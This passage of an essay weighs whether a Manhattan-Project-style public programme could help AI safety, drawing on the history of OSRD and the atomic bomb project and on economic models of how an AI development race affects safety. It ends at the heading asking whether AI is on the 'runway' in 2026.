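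OSRD's managers funded competing approaches at the same time for only some problems. They did so for fission and for malaria, where they supported animal tests of more than 14,000 compounds. In radar the basic science was further along, and a single large laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made most of the progress by repeatedly improving its designs. Parallel funding can also cause delay. While some companies worked on growing penicillin from mould, OSRD was also funding attempts to synthesise it. The companies reportedly hesitated to build large plants that a synthetic drug might soon make worthless. The synthetic programme failed, and Allied troops received penicillin grown from mould.

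Much of the evidence that OSRD was well managed comes from people who ran it, and Gross and Sampat warn that some of them had policies to promote. Those managers were probably right about motivation, though. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, later wrote that "human beings outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle." By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD's research had involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists.

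### What wartime research did to later invention

The effect of OSRD's money after the war is easier to measure. For *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and identified 3,137 patented inventions that came from wartime funding, including several hundred from the Manhattan Project. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or in recent times.

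They divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one county and one field of technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster they calculated the OSRD share, meaning the proportion of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then followed patenting in these clusters from 1930 to 1970, using an equation that in simplified form is:

ln(patents) = β × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

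The cluster effect accounts for some places always patenting more than others, and the year effect accounts for national rises and falls in patenting. The equation has a separate β for each year, which measures how strongly the wartime share was associated with extra patenting that year. If OSRD had chosen places where patenting was already growing faster, β would have been rising before the war.

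Until 1940, clusters that later received more OSRD money had grown at about the same rate as the others. Their patenting jumped during the war, fell back when it ended, and then rose for decades. Gross and Sampat report that a doubling of the OSRD share went with about 20% more patenting by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. They seem to read their regression coefficients directly as percentages, which overstates the effect a little. With logarithms on both sides, a coefficient of 0.2 means about 15% more patents for a doubling. In a separate comparison, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year by 1970 than clusters with no OSRD funding.

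Gross and Sampat conclude that the wartime work brought together enough skilled people and companies to attract others. The extra patents did not come mainly from OSRD's contractors or from inventions that cited OSRD patents, and the pattern was similar in clusters that received little government research money after the war. In Middlesex County, home of MIT's radar laboratory, patenting in communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell, and by 1965 was more than ten times its prewar level.

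After the war, American patenting in the technologies that the Office of Scientific Research and Development had funded most heavily grew over 50% more than patenting in the same technologies in Britain and France. This is strong evidence that a brief period of public funding can have a lasting effect on both what a country invents and how much.

OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, so something else about those places could explain part of the result, although their similar growth before 1940 makes this less likely. Some of the gain was probably research moving from one place to another, because patenting declined in clusters that received only a little OSRD funding. The whole effect came from counties that had been in the top 5% for patenting in the 1930s, which suggests that the money strengthened existing centres rather than creating new ones. Gross and Sampat say it is difficult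 to know whether the results would hold today, when research is larger and more global. Patent counts also don't measure whether the inventions made anyone safer. If a government funded AI safety in the same way, the companies and expertise that built up around the work might later move to capability research, where there is more money.

### What another government could copy

A government could copy much of this without a war. It could fund several methods at once, start building before it knew which would work, issue contracts within days, and keep researchers in close contact with the people who would use their results. The United States did some of this in Operation Warp Speed, its Covid-19 vaccine programme, which took the Manhattan Project as an explicit model. It ran trials of several vaccines in parallel and paid for factories before the trials had finished. Gross and Sampat count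 it as a success, though a pandemic is also an emergency, and the government again knew exactly what it wanted to buy.

Gross and Sampat think, however, that the pandemic response was too narrow, because the country also needed better treatments, tests and ways of running hospitals. OSRD had worked on dozens of problems at once, for several branches of the military. A shorter essay, *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), argues that this broader effort is a better model than the Manhattan Project for some research problems today. AI safety may well be one of them, since it includes many separate problems and many developers would have to use the results.

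Other parts of the Manhattan Project are much harder to reproduce. Few companies would now build something like Hanford for a dollar's profit, and few legislatures would approve a fifteenfold rise in a budget they were not allowed to examine. Groves could take scarce materials from other users because the whole economy was already organised for war. Also, no American company was trying to build its own atomic bomb, so he never had to outbid one for physicists or equipment. A government starting a crash programme in AI would have to hire its researchers from companies that can pay them more.

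## Did the Manhattan Project's scientists control its safety and its use?

Turchin and Denkenberger's argument for a Manhattan Project in AI depends partly on the claim that the atomic scientists were unusually careful. The scientists were largely in charge of preventing accidents while they built and tested the bomb, with mixed results, but they had very little say over how the government used it.

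### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the theory of the bomb, asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to react and release energy. If that energy ignited the surrounding air, the reaction could spread around the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, as later saying it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance.

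Compton's colleagues soon calculated that it would not happen. The fullest account of their reasoning is LA-602, a secret report that three project scientists wrote in 1946 and that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. Turchin and Denkenberger cite this report, but the three scientists wrote it after bombs had already exploded over New Mexico and Japan, and they also had much larger bombs in mind.

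A fire in the air can spread only if each region it enters produces energy faster than it loses it. Reactions between nitrogen nuclei produce the energy. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and radiate it away, and because air is transparent the radiation escapes. The authors could therefore compare the two rates at each temperature:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

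If the safety factor fell below 1, the fire could spread.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the project's physicists adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, which they considered the most disastrous assumption. They also assumed that each nucleus had a target area of about 2 barns, a unit that measures how easy a nucleus is to hit. The highest values in experiments where other particles struck nitrogen had been about an eighth of a barn. They also considered whether an explosion over the ocean could add dangerous amounts of hydrogen to the air as steam.

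Even with all these assumptions, the losses exceeded the energy produced at every temperature. But the authors were disturbed that the safety factor became quite small at around 10 million electronvolts, which is more than 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. In a larger fireball, the radiation would also collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy. But the authors pointed out that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They asked for further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment.

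This was impressive safety work, and it supports Turchin and Denkenberger's view of the people involved. However, it depended on a theory good enough to establish a worst case. The scientists could replace each unknown with a very pessimistic number and see whether the answer changed. AI researchers have no comparable upper limit on what a highly capable system might do, so they could not make the equivalent calculation, even if they were equally careful.

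### The Chicago reactor and two deaths at Los Alamos

The scientists accepted more risk with the Chicago reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built it in a squash court under the stands of the university's stadium, in the middle of a large city, without a radiation shield or a cooling system. Fermi relied on neutron-absorbing rods, and he had his team withdraw the last one in small steps while he compared the neutron count at each step with his prediction. The reactor behaved as he expected, and he kept its power to about half a watt. Compton had approved the experiment without asking the president of the university, and although his judgement was sound, nobody outside the project had a chance to question it.

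The scientists were much less careful with the bomb's plutonium. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core at Los Alamos to see how well they reflected neutrons back into it. He was working at night without a scientific colleague, which broke the safety rules. He dropped a brick onto the core, setting off a brief chain reaction, and died of radiation sickness less than four weeks later. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core, with only a screwdriver blade to keep it from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory then stopped assembling such experiments by hand.

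Japan had already announced its surrender when Daghlian dropped the brick, so wartime urgency does not explain these deaths. Slotin died in the same year that Los Alamos produced LA-602. The laboratory had taken great care over a remote danger to the whole planet, yet it let a skilled man rely on a screwdriver in an experiment he had done many times. Talented scientists may be especially prone to taking such risks because they have good reason to trust their own skill. A project that employs them still needs someone with the authority to stop an experiment.

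### Were later bomb programmes less careful?

Turchin and Denkenberger's example of later carelessness is a Soviet exercise held at Totskoye in September 1954 with about 45,000 soldiers. But the United States had been exposing its own soldiers to nuclear explosions since 1951 in the Desert Rock exercises in Nevada, where troops watched from trenches and some then advanced toward the blast site. The Soviet exercise therefore can't show that the later programme was less careful than the American one.

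In their Indian example, the dropped explosives did not detonate. Daghlian and Slotin also let something drop, and both of them died.

They could have made a stronger case with the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, which released large amounts of radioactive waste into a nearby river from 1949 and where a waste tank exploded in 1957. The Soviet programme may well have been more dangerous overall, though Hanford also released radioactive material. Settling the question would require comparing accidents and exposures across whole programmes. Desert Rock raises a different problem for their argument, which is that even if the founding scientists were unusually careful, their caution did not govern what the programme did later. Within six years of finishing the first bomb, the United States government was marching soldiers toward nuclear explosions.

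### The German threat disappears

Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 American intelligence had good evidence that it would not. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe, found papers in Strasbourg that November showing that German research was still at an early stage.

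Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Groves shook him in March 1944 by remarking over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. When it became clear that Germany had abandoned its project, Rotblat saw no further reason to stay, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

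Before Rotblat left the project, security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily disproved it because the agents had invented conversations and given them dates. The head of intelligence conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. In *Retrospective*, John Holdren, a physicist who later became a White House science adviser, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds after the German threat had gone.

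Rotblat later asked why others with the same motive had stayed. Most often they told him that they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought that most scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how their work would be used. He was recalling this forty years later and had an obvious interest in how he compared with them, but the reasons are all believable. Only the fear for careers suggests that the government was keeping people on the project against their consciences.

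Some of the scientists may also not have known what Rotblat knew. A committee of Chicago scientists wrote in June 1945 that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe, about six months after the discoveries in Strasbourg. If they meant it literally, the government had let them go on working against a rival that its own intelligence had largely ruled out. The scientists could not judge whether they were still in a race, because they depended on officials to tell them how far behind Germany was.

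### The decision to use the bomb

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its official function, which the Nuclear Museum quotes, covered wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research and legislation. It did not include advising on whether to drop the bomb, and planning for that was already well advanced. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, includes the background report that Groves prepared in April for the new president, Harry Truman. Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". By early May a group of officers and scientists was discussing specific cities, including Hiroshima.

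The Interim Committee met on 31 May with its four scientific advisers: Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Lawrence had suggested demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese first. The group discussed this over lunch and rejected it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives the reasons: the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon would lose its shock value. The committee preferred to bomb a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses, without warning.

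Compton reported this to his laboratory in Chicago, where seven scientists under James Franck, a Nobel laureate, wrote a reply within days. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. They did not rule out bombing Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved.

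They also had an argument for readers who thought no agreement was possible. Other countries did not yet know for certain that a bomb would work, and using one would show them that it did. If an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start and extend its lead in the meantime. This is a good argument even for someone who cares only about American security, and no one in authority seems to have answered it.

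Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town. Franck left the report with an assistant, and Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save. Officials later inked out parts of every copy. The committee had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", but a censor changed the wording to refer to tactical considerations instead of people.

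The four scientific advisers gave their own view on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They reported that their fellow scientists disagreed with one another, but they themselves saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and asking how they might cooperate. They added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems.

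Szilard, who had helped start the project in 1939 and served on Franck's committee, then tried to reach Truman directly. His first petition, dated 3 July, asked the president not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. According to a note to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, it received 59 signatures in Chicago, and he rewrote it to attract more. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed it. Officials later drew up lists that marked each signer as "Important" or "Not Important".

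Compton also arranged a secret poll of the Chicago laboratory that July. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is most effective militarily | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
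| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nearly three-quarters of the Chicago scientists polled wanted some kind of demonstration before full use, and only 19 opposed any military use. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was ambiguous. It could mean bombing an isolated base or a city, so a supporter of the attack on Hiroshima could claim that the attack qualified. The poll covered only one of the project's laboratories. It suggests that the Chicago scientists would have used the bomb more cautiously than the government did, but probably not that they would have refused to use it.

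These documents reached different people, and most had no visible effect:

| Document | Who received it before Hiroshima | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 11 June | Stimson's office. An aide sent Stimson a summary on 26 June. | The Interim Committee had already reaffirmed its plan on 21 June. |
| Scientific advisers' report, 16 June | Stimson and the Interim Committee | The committee kept to military use and recommended telling Stalin about the bomb. |
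| Memorandum from Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy, asking for a warning to Japan, 27 June | Stimson | Nothing |
| Chicago poll, July | Compton | Nothing |
| Szilard's final petition, 17 July | Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it. | Nothing |

The scientists came closest to success with the proposal to tell Stalin about the bomb, which many of them supported whether or not they agreed with Franck. The advisers had wanted to invite suggestions for cooperation, but at the Potsdam conference in July Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

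### How long the lead lasted

Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium design. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, had also passed on information. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, closely followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

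The Soviet Union tested a bomb just over four years after Hiroshima, sooner than American officials had expected. Groves thought the American monopoly might last as long as twenty years, and in July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Franck and colleagues had been far more accurate. They estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start once they knew the bomb existed, and eight or ten to draw level. Bush and his deputy Conant had also warned Stimson in September 1944 that the monopoly could not last.

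Franck's committee made its forecast without assuming any spying. It pointed out that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940 and could repeat the American work within a few years, however hard the United States tried to hide it. The committee also doubted that the United States could deny other countries uranium, since a country as large as the Soviet Union was likely to have its own. Espionage probably saved the Soviet programme a year or two, but the programme would have succeeded without it.

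The cases of Fuchs and Hall weaken the idea that conscientious scientists make a project safe. Fuchs was a committed communist, and Hall later said he had feared what an American monopoly might lead to. Both acted on principle, as Rotblat did, and their principles led them to help a rival build the bomb sooner. Meanwhile, the project's security officers assembled a false case against Rotblat, and Groves kept Szilard under surveillance.

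The four years of monopoly also show how a government used its lead. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations in 1946, but the negotiations failed, and it kept building bombs throughout. The scientists who had created the lead could not decide how their government used it.

### Who decides once the state pays

Truman took Kyoto, the old capital of Japan, off the list of targets because Stimson objected to bombing it. Stimson could change the plans because he was a cabinet member who met Truman regularly, while the 70 people who signed the petition in Chicago could not get a letter to the president.

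Historians disagree about how much even Truman decided. Burr reports that Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin see a real choice between different forms of diplomacy and war. Barton Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned whether to use the bomb, and Robert Norris calls his decision one "not to override previous plans". If Bernstein and Norris are right, the bomb was going to be used unless the president deliberately intervened. The project's cost added to the pressure to use it. Franck and colleagues expected people to argue that Congress and the public would want a return on so much money.

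Scientists arguably should not have had the final say. They were unelected, and, as the four advisers acknowledged, knowing how to build a bomb did not qualify them to conduct a war. But the secrecy that kept the scientists' views from the president also kept the public and nearly all of Congress from knowing there was a decision to make, which left it to a handful of officials.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that an American president can still order the launch of nuclear weapons alone, and compares this with the heads of AI companies, who decide individually whether to release systems that could eventually harm millions. A government AI project would transfer some of the executives' power to the president and a few officials. This might be an improvement, since voters can remove a president, but it would not give researchers that power, however carefully the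 government had chosen them.

The scientists' influence also declined as the work progressed. In 1942 the government could not have built a bomb without them, and they might have been able to insist on conditions. By the summer of 1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its part, and Rotblat's departure had not noticeably delayed the project. Researchers who want a say in how a government uses their AI system would have to get it in writing before building the system.

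## When can public money change which AI project succeeds first?

The Manhattan Project had no private rival, and its German rival turned out to have barely started. A government that wanted a careful AI project to succeed first would be joining a race in which companies are already well ahead. Its money might change both who wins and how carefully everyone competes. A subsidy that puts a careful developer in the lead achieves little if that developer then has to become less careful to stay there.

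### How competition reduces safety

Turchin and colleagues cited a finding by Nick Bostrom and others that a race with fewer teams is safer. It comes from a short mathematical model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams trying to build the first AI. Chance gives each team a capability c somewhere between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

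score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the other teams. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins whatever precautions it takes, but a mediocre team can win by skipping precautions when μ is small.

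Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

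s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the level of safety, and so does doubling their enmity.

Knowing more changes what a team does. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the top team always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its distance ahead of the second team. It can afford precautions only up to the point where the second team would find it worthwhile to take more risk and overtake it. As long as competition is too tight for any team to choose complete safety, the results are:

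| What the teams know | Safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ / (en) | 1 − μ / (en) |
| Their own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − μn / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e (for the top team) | 1 − μ / [e(n + 1)] |

Setting μ to 1 gives a sense of the sizes involved. Some low-enmity cases need a second version of the formula because a team may reach complete safety in them.

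| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know nothing | If they know their own capability | If they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody knows the value of μ or e for real AI, so the direction of each effect is more useful than the percentages. More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

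The 2013 model's result about information is the least secure. Its teams choose their level of safety once, so they cannot make an agreement and check whether the others are keeping it. Later models allow more of this and suggest the opposite. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite one in which public knowledge of capabilities reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, summarises it as finding that firms can keep racing forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. A government should probably not take the 2013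 model as a reason to prefer secrecy.

### What a subsidy changes

The model by Armstrong and colleagues does not include money, and its teams all have the same goals and care equally about safety. They differ in safety only because they differ in capability. This is a problem for anyone who wants to fund the most conscientious developer, because in a close race that developer may behave much like its rivals.

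We can add a subsidy to the model by treating it as extra capability. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the probability of disaster is 70%. A subsidy that adds 0.2 to the leader's capability lowers this to 50%. If the government gives the same subsidy to the second team instead, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the probability of disaster rises to 90%. Subsidizing the second team makes the race safer only if it adds more than 0.6, which puts that team further ahead than the old leader was. In this model, a smaller subsidy to the second team makes disaster more likely than no subsidy would.

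The government could also pay teams to merge, which reduces n, or fund research that makes safety slow teams down less. Halving the slowdown from complete safety would have the same effect as doubling μ. With two hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, this would lower the probability of disaster from 67% to 42%, and the government would not have to guess which team would win.

Jensen and colleagues include money directly. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

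performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

The exponents α and β measure how well extra computing turns into safety and performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to solve the model for two developers, then lowered the price of computing for one of them, which amounts to a subsidy.

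Unless θ was low, a small subsidy made a disaster more likely, because the developer used part of its cheap computing to compete harder and capability grew faster than safety. With a very large subsidy, the other developer could hardly compete, so the subsidised one could focus on safety, and the probability of a safe outcome approached 100%.

They also tested subsidies for a safety-conscious developer, meaning one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. Subsidising a developer that was much more safety-conscious than its competitor usually improved safety, but subsidising one that was only somewhat more safety-conscious often reduced it. A government would therefore need to know how much safer its preferred developer is, not just which one is safer. These results are for chosen parameter values in a model where nobody can enter or leave the race, so we can't infer from them how large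 a real subsidy would have to be. But they agree with the simpler model that a limited subsidy can be the most dangerous kind.

### Rewards, penalties and falling behind

A government might instead reward any developer that behaves safely. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with penalties, using a race model from *To regulate or not* (2019). Each race is between two developers and lasts 100 rounds on average. A developer that plays safe pays a cost of 1 each round and moves at speed 1. One that plays unsafe pays nothing and, in the main comparison, moves at speed 1.5. The two share an income of 4 per round, and the prize for finishing first is 10,000. An unsafe winner loses everything with probability p. The simulated population contains 100 such developers, which tend to copy whichever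 strategy is earning more.

Two unsafe developers reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, but they run a risk p of losing it. They do better than the safe pair only if 1.5 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, which means a risk below 33%. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads when the risk is below 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers tend to become unsafe even though everyone would be better off if they were all safe.

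Han and colleagues then let safe developers give up some of their own speed, either to slow down unsafe rivals or to speed up safe ones. Between 33% and 78%, penalties reduced unsafe behaviour at least as well as rewards in most cases, even when the punisher lost as much speed as its target. Rewards did better only when they were both large and efficient, for example when a developer gave up 1.5 units of speed to give another developer 3. Below 33%, efficient penalties, unlike rewards, suppressed fast development that would have benefited everyone. The researchers therefore suggest rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the danger is clearly high.

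This is only indirect support for public funding. In the model, safe developers reward other safe developers, so a safe developer racing against an unsafe one gets no help, which is when a government would want to intervene. In the model, a disaster also harms only the developer that caused it. If a disaster harmed everyone, unsafe development would be worse for society at levels of risk that a developer would still be tempted to take.

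Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race with human volunteers, who played in pairs. A safe choice moved players forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Races lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

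People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted this before collecting data. A separate measure of people's attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, this raised the odds by about 80%, at least for someone who had played safe in the last round and was level in the race. People who were ahead tended to play more safely and people who were behind less safely, but the evidence for this is weaker, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

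These findings are exploratory and come from a game, so company executives may behave differently. But if the findings are right, a subsidy that visibly puts one developer in front would make it more careful and its rivals less careful. That is dangerous if the rivals still have a chance of catching up, but tolerable otherwise.

### An illustration of what a budget buys

The models so far describe how carefully people race. A simpler calculation illustrates how much money it would take to change who wins. Its rules are invented, so its percentages are not forecasts.

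Suppose that the time each project needs to finish is random, and that its rate of finishing, r, is proportional to its budget raised to the power b. The safe project then finishes first with probability

r_safe / (r_safe + sum of the rivals' rates)

Doubling the budget doubles the rate if b is 1, but doubling the rate takes four times the budget if b is 0.5. Gan assumes 0.5 for the effect of computing on the pace of research. The rivals together spend $725 billion, about what the four largest American technology companies plan to invest in 2026. A public budget of $125 billion is about 0.4% of American GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project in its peak year.

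| Safe project's budget | Rivals | Chance of finishing first, b = 1 | Chance of finishing first, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | One, with $725 billion | 1.4% | 10.5% |
| $125 billion | One, with $725 billion | 14.7% | 29% |
| $125 billion | Four, with about $181 billion each | 14.7% | 17% |

Diminishing returns help the smaller project against a single large rival, because much of the rival's money adds little. They help less against four separate companies, because each gets good value from its smaller budget. With b at 0.5, the safe project would need $2.9 trillion to have an even chance against all four.

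A rival's head start lowers the safe project's chance of finishing first. If the rival starts T years earlier, that chance is multiplied by exp(−r_rival × T), the probability that the rival has not finished before the safe project starts. If there is one rival, which would take four years on average, a one-year head start cuts the safe project's chance from 14.7% to 11.5%. If the government needed three years to hire people and build data centres, giving the rival a three-year start, the chance would fall to about 7%.

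The same $125 billion does more for a developer that is already in the race. If one of the four companies were the careful one, it would begin with a 25% chance of succeeding first, and the money would raise this to 36% if b is 1 or 30% if b is 0.5. A $10 billion subsidy would add about one percentage point.

Public money also makes the first success come sooner. If the rival alone would take four years on average, adding a $125 billion project with b at 1 shortens the average wait for the first success to about 3.4 years. Safety researchers outside the race would have about seven months less to work, and the safe project would probably still lose.

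### What the illustration leaves out

This model represents success as one lucky event, so a small project always has a fair chance. Real projects have to get through many steps, and luck tends to even out over them. If the work took five equal steps in sequence, and each project's rate at every step followed the same rule, the 14.7% chance against one rival would fall to 0.5%, and the 29% chance to 9%. An underfunded project therefore has a better chance if the remaining problem is a single insight rather than a long piece of engineering.

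The illustration also assumes that safety precautions take nothing from a project's budget. If the safe project spent half of its $125 billion on safety work that did not speed it up, its chance of succeeding first would fall from 14.7% to 7.9%. It also assumes that budgets stay fixed, but a company might cut its own spending when it receives a subsidy (crowding out) or raise it when a public rival appears. A foreign government might also start its own programme.

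The table may understate the public project's chances, because the companies' $725 billion pays for much besides frontier research. If only a quarter of it went to frontier research, a public project that spent all of its $125 billion on research would have a 41% chance of succeeding first with b at 1. The companies do not publish how much they spend on frontier research, so the true odds could be several times better than those in the table.

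The illustration also doesn't show how large the winner's lead would be, but Gan's model can estimate it. The model covers what he calls the takeoff period, which runs from an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a lab racing at full speed takes 18 months, a figure Gan borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His formula implies that a lab with twice as much research computing throughout would take 14.4 months, and one with four times as much would take 11.2. Doubling a leading company's research computing would be enormously expensive and would give it a lead of less than four months over a rival that was previously its equal.

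That is small compared with the "safety time gap" of several years that Turchin and Denkenberger had in mind, and with the delay that Gan's three labs would choose together. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%. If the race continued but every lab had to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the probability would fall only to 53.6%. Gan takes the 75% from the same scenario and presents it as an illustration, and his results are smaller when he starts from a lower risk. But the comparison suggests that it is much harder to gain time by getting ahead of rivals than by getting them to slow down.

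### When a crash programme can help

Levin and Maas argue that money turns into progress at a steady rate only once research reaches a certain stage, so the reasoning above would apply only from that stage on. They use "surface area" to mean how easily people can divide a research problem into parts and work on them simultaneously. A problem that depends on a series of theoretical breakthroughs has a small surface area, and hiring thousands more scientists would not help much. Once researchers know which smaller problems they have to solve, the surface area grows and a large budget becomes useful.

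They call the period after this point the runway. During the runway, a government could use a crash programme to do in perhaps three to eight years what would otherwise take more than a decade. Before the runway, it would mostly waste its money. The US Defense Department's research agency did roughly this from 1983 to 1993, spending about $100 million a year on machine intelligence without understanding what it would require.

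Levin and Maas saw three possibilities in 2020. They thought it most likely that AGI still needed more basic research before the runway would appear. The runway might also have already begun, so that developers only had to make existing models much larger. Or there might never be a runway, because AGI would come from one last discovery that cost almost nothing to apply. In that case a huge budget would give no great advantage, and a small team might succeed first.

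They proposed six signs that AGI research had reached the runway. Researchers would have a list of sub-problems whose solutions would together produce AGI. They would know how performance depends on computing, data and other things money can buy. Progress would depend more on equipment than on rare talent, there would be several ways around each obstacle, and experiments would give quick results. Companies and governments would also start to act as though they had private information, for instance by suddenly raising far more money.

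### Is AI on the runway in 2026?

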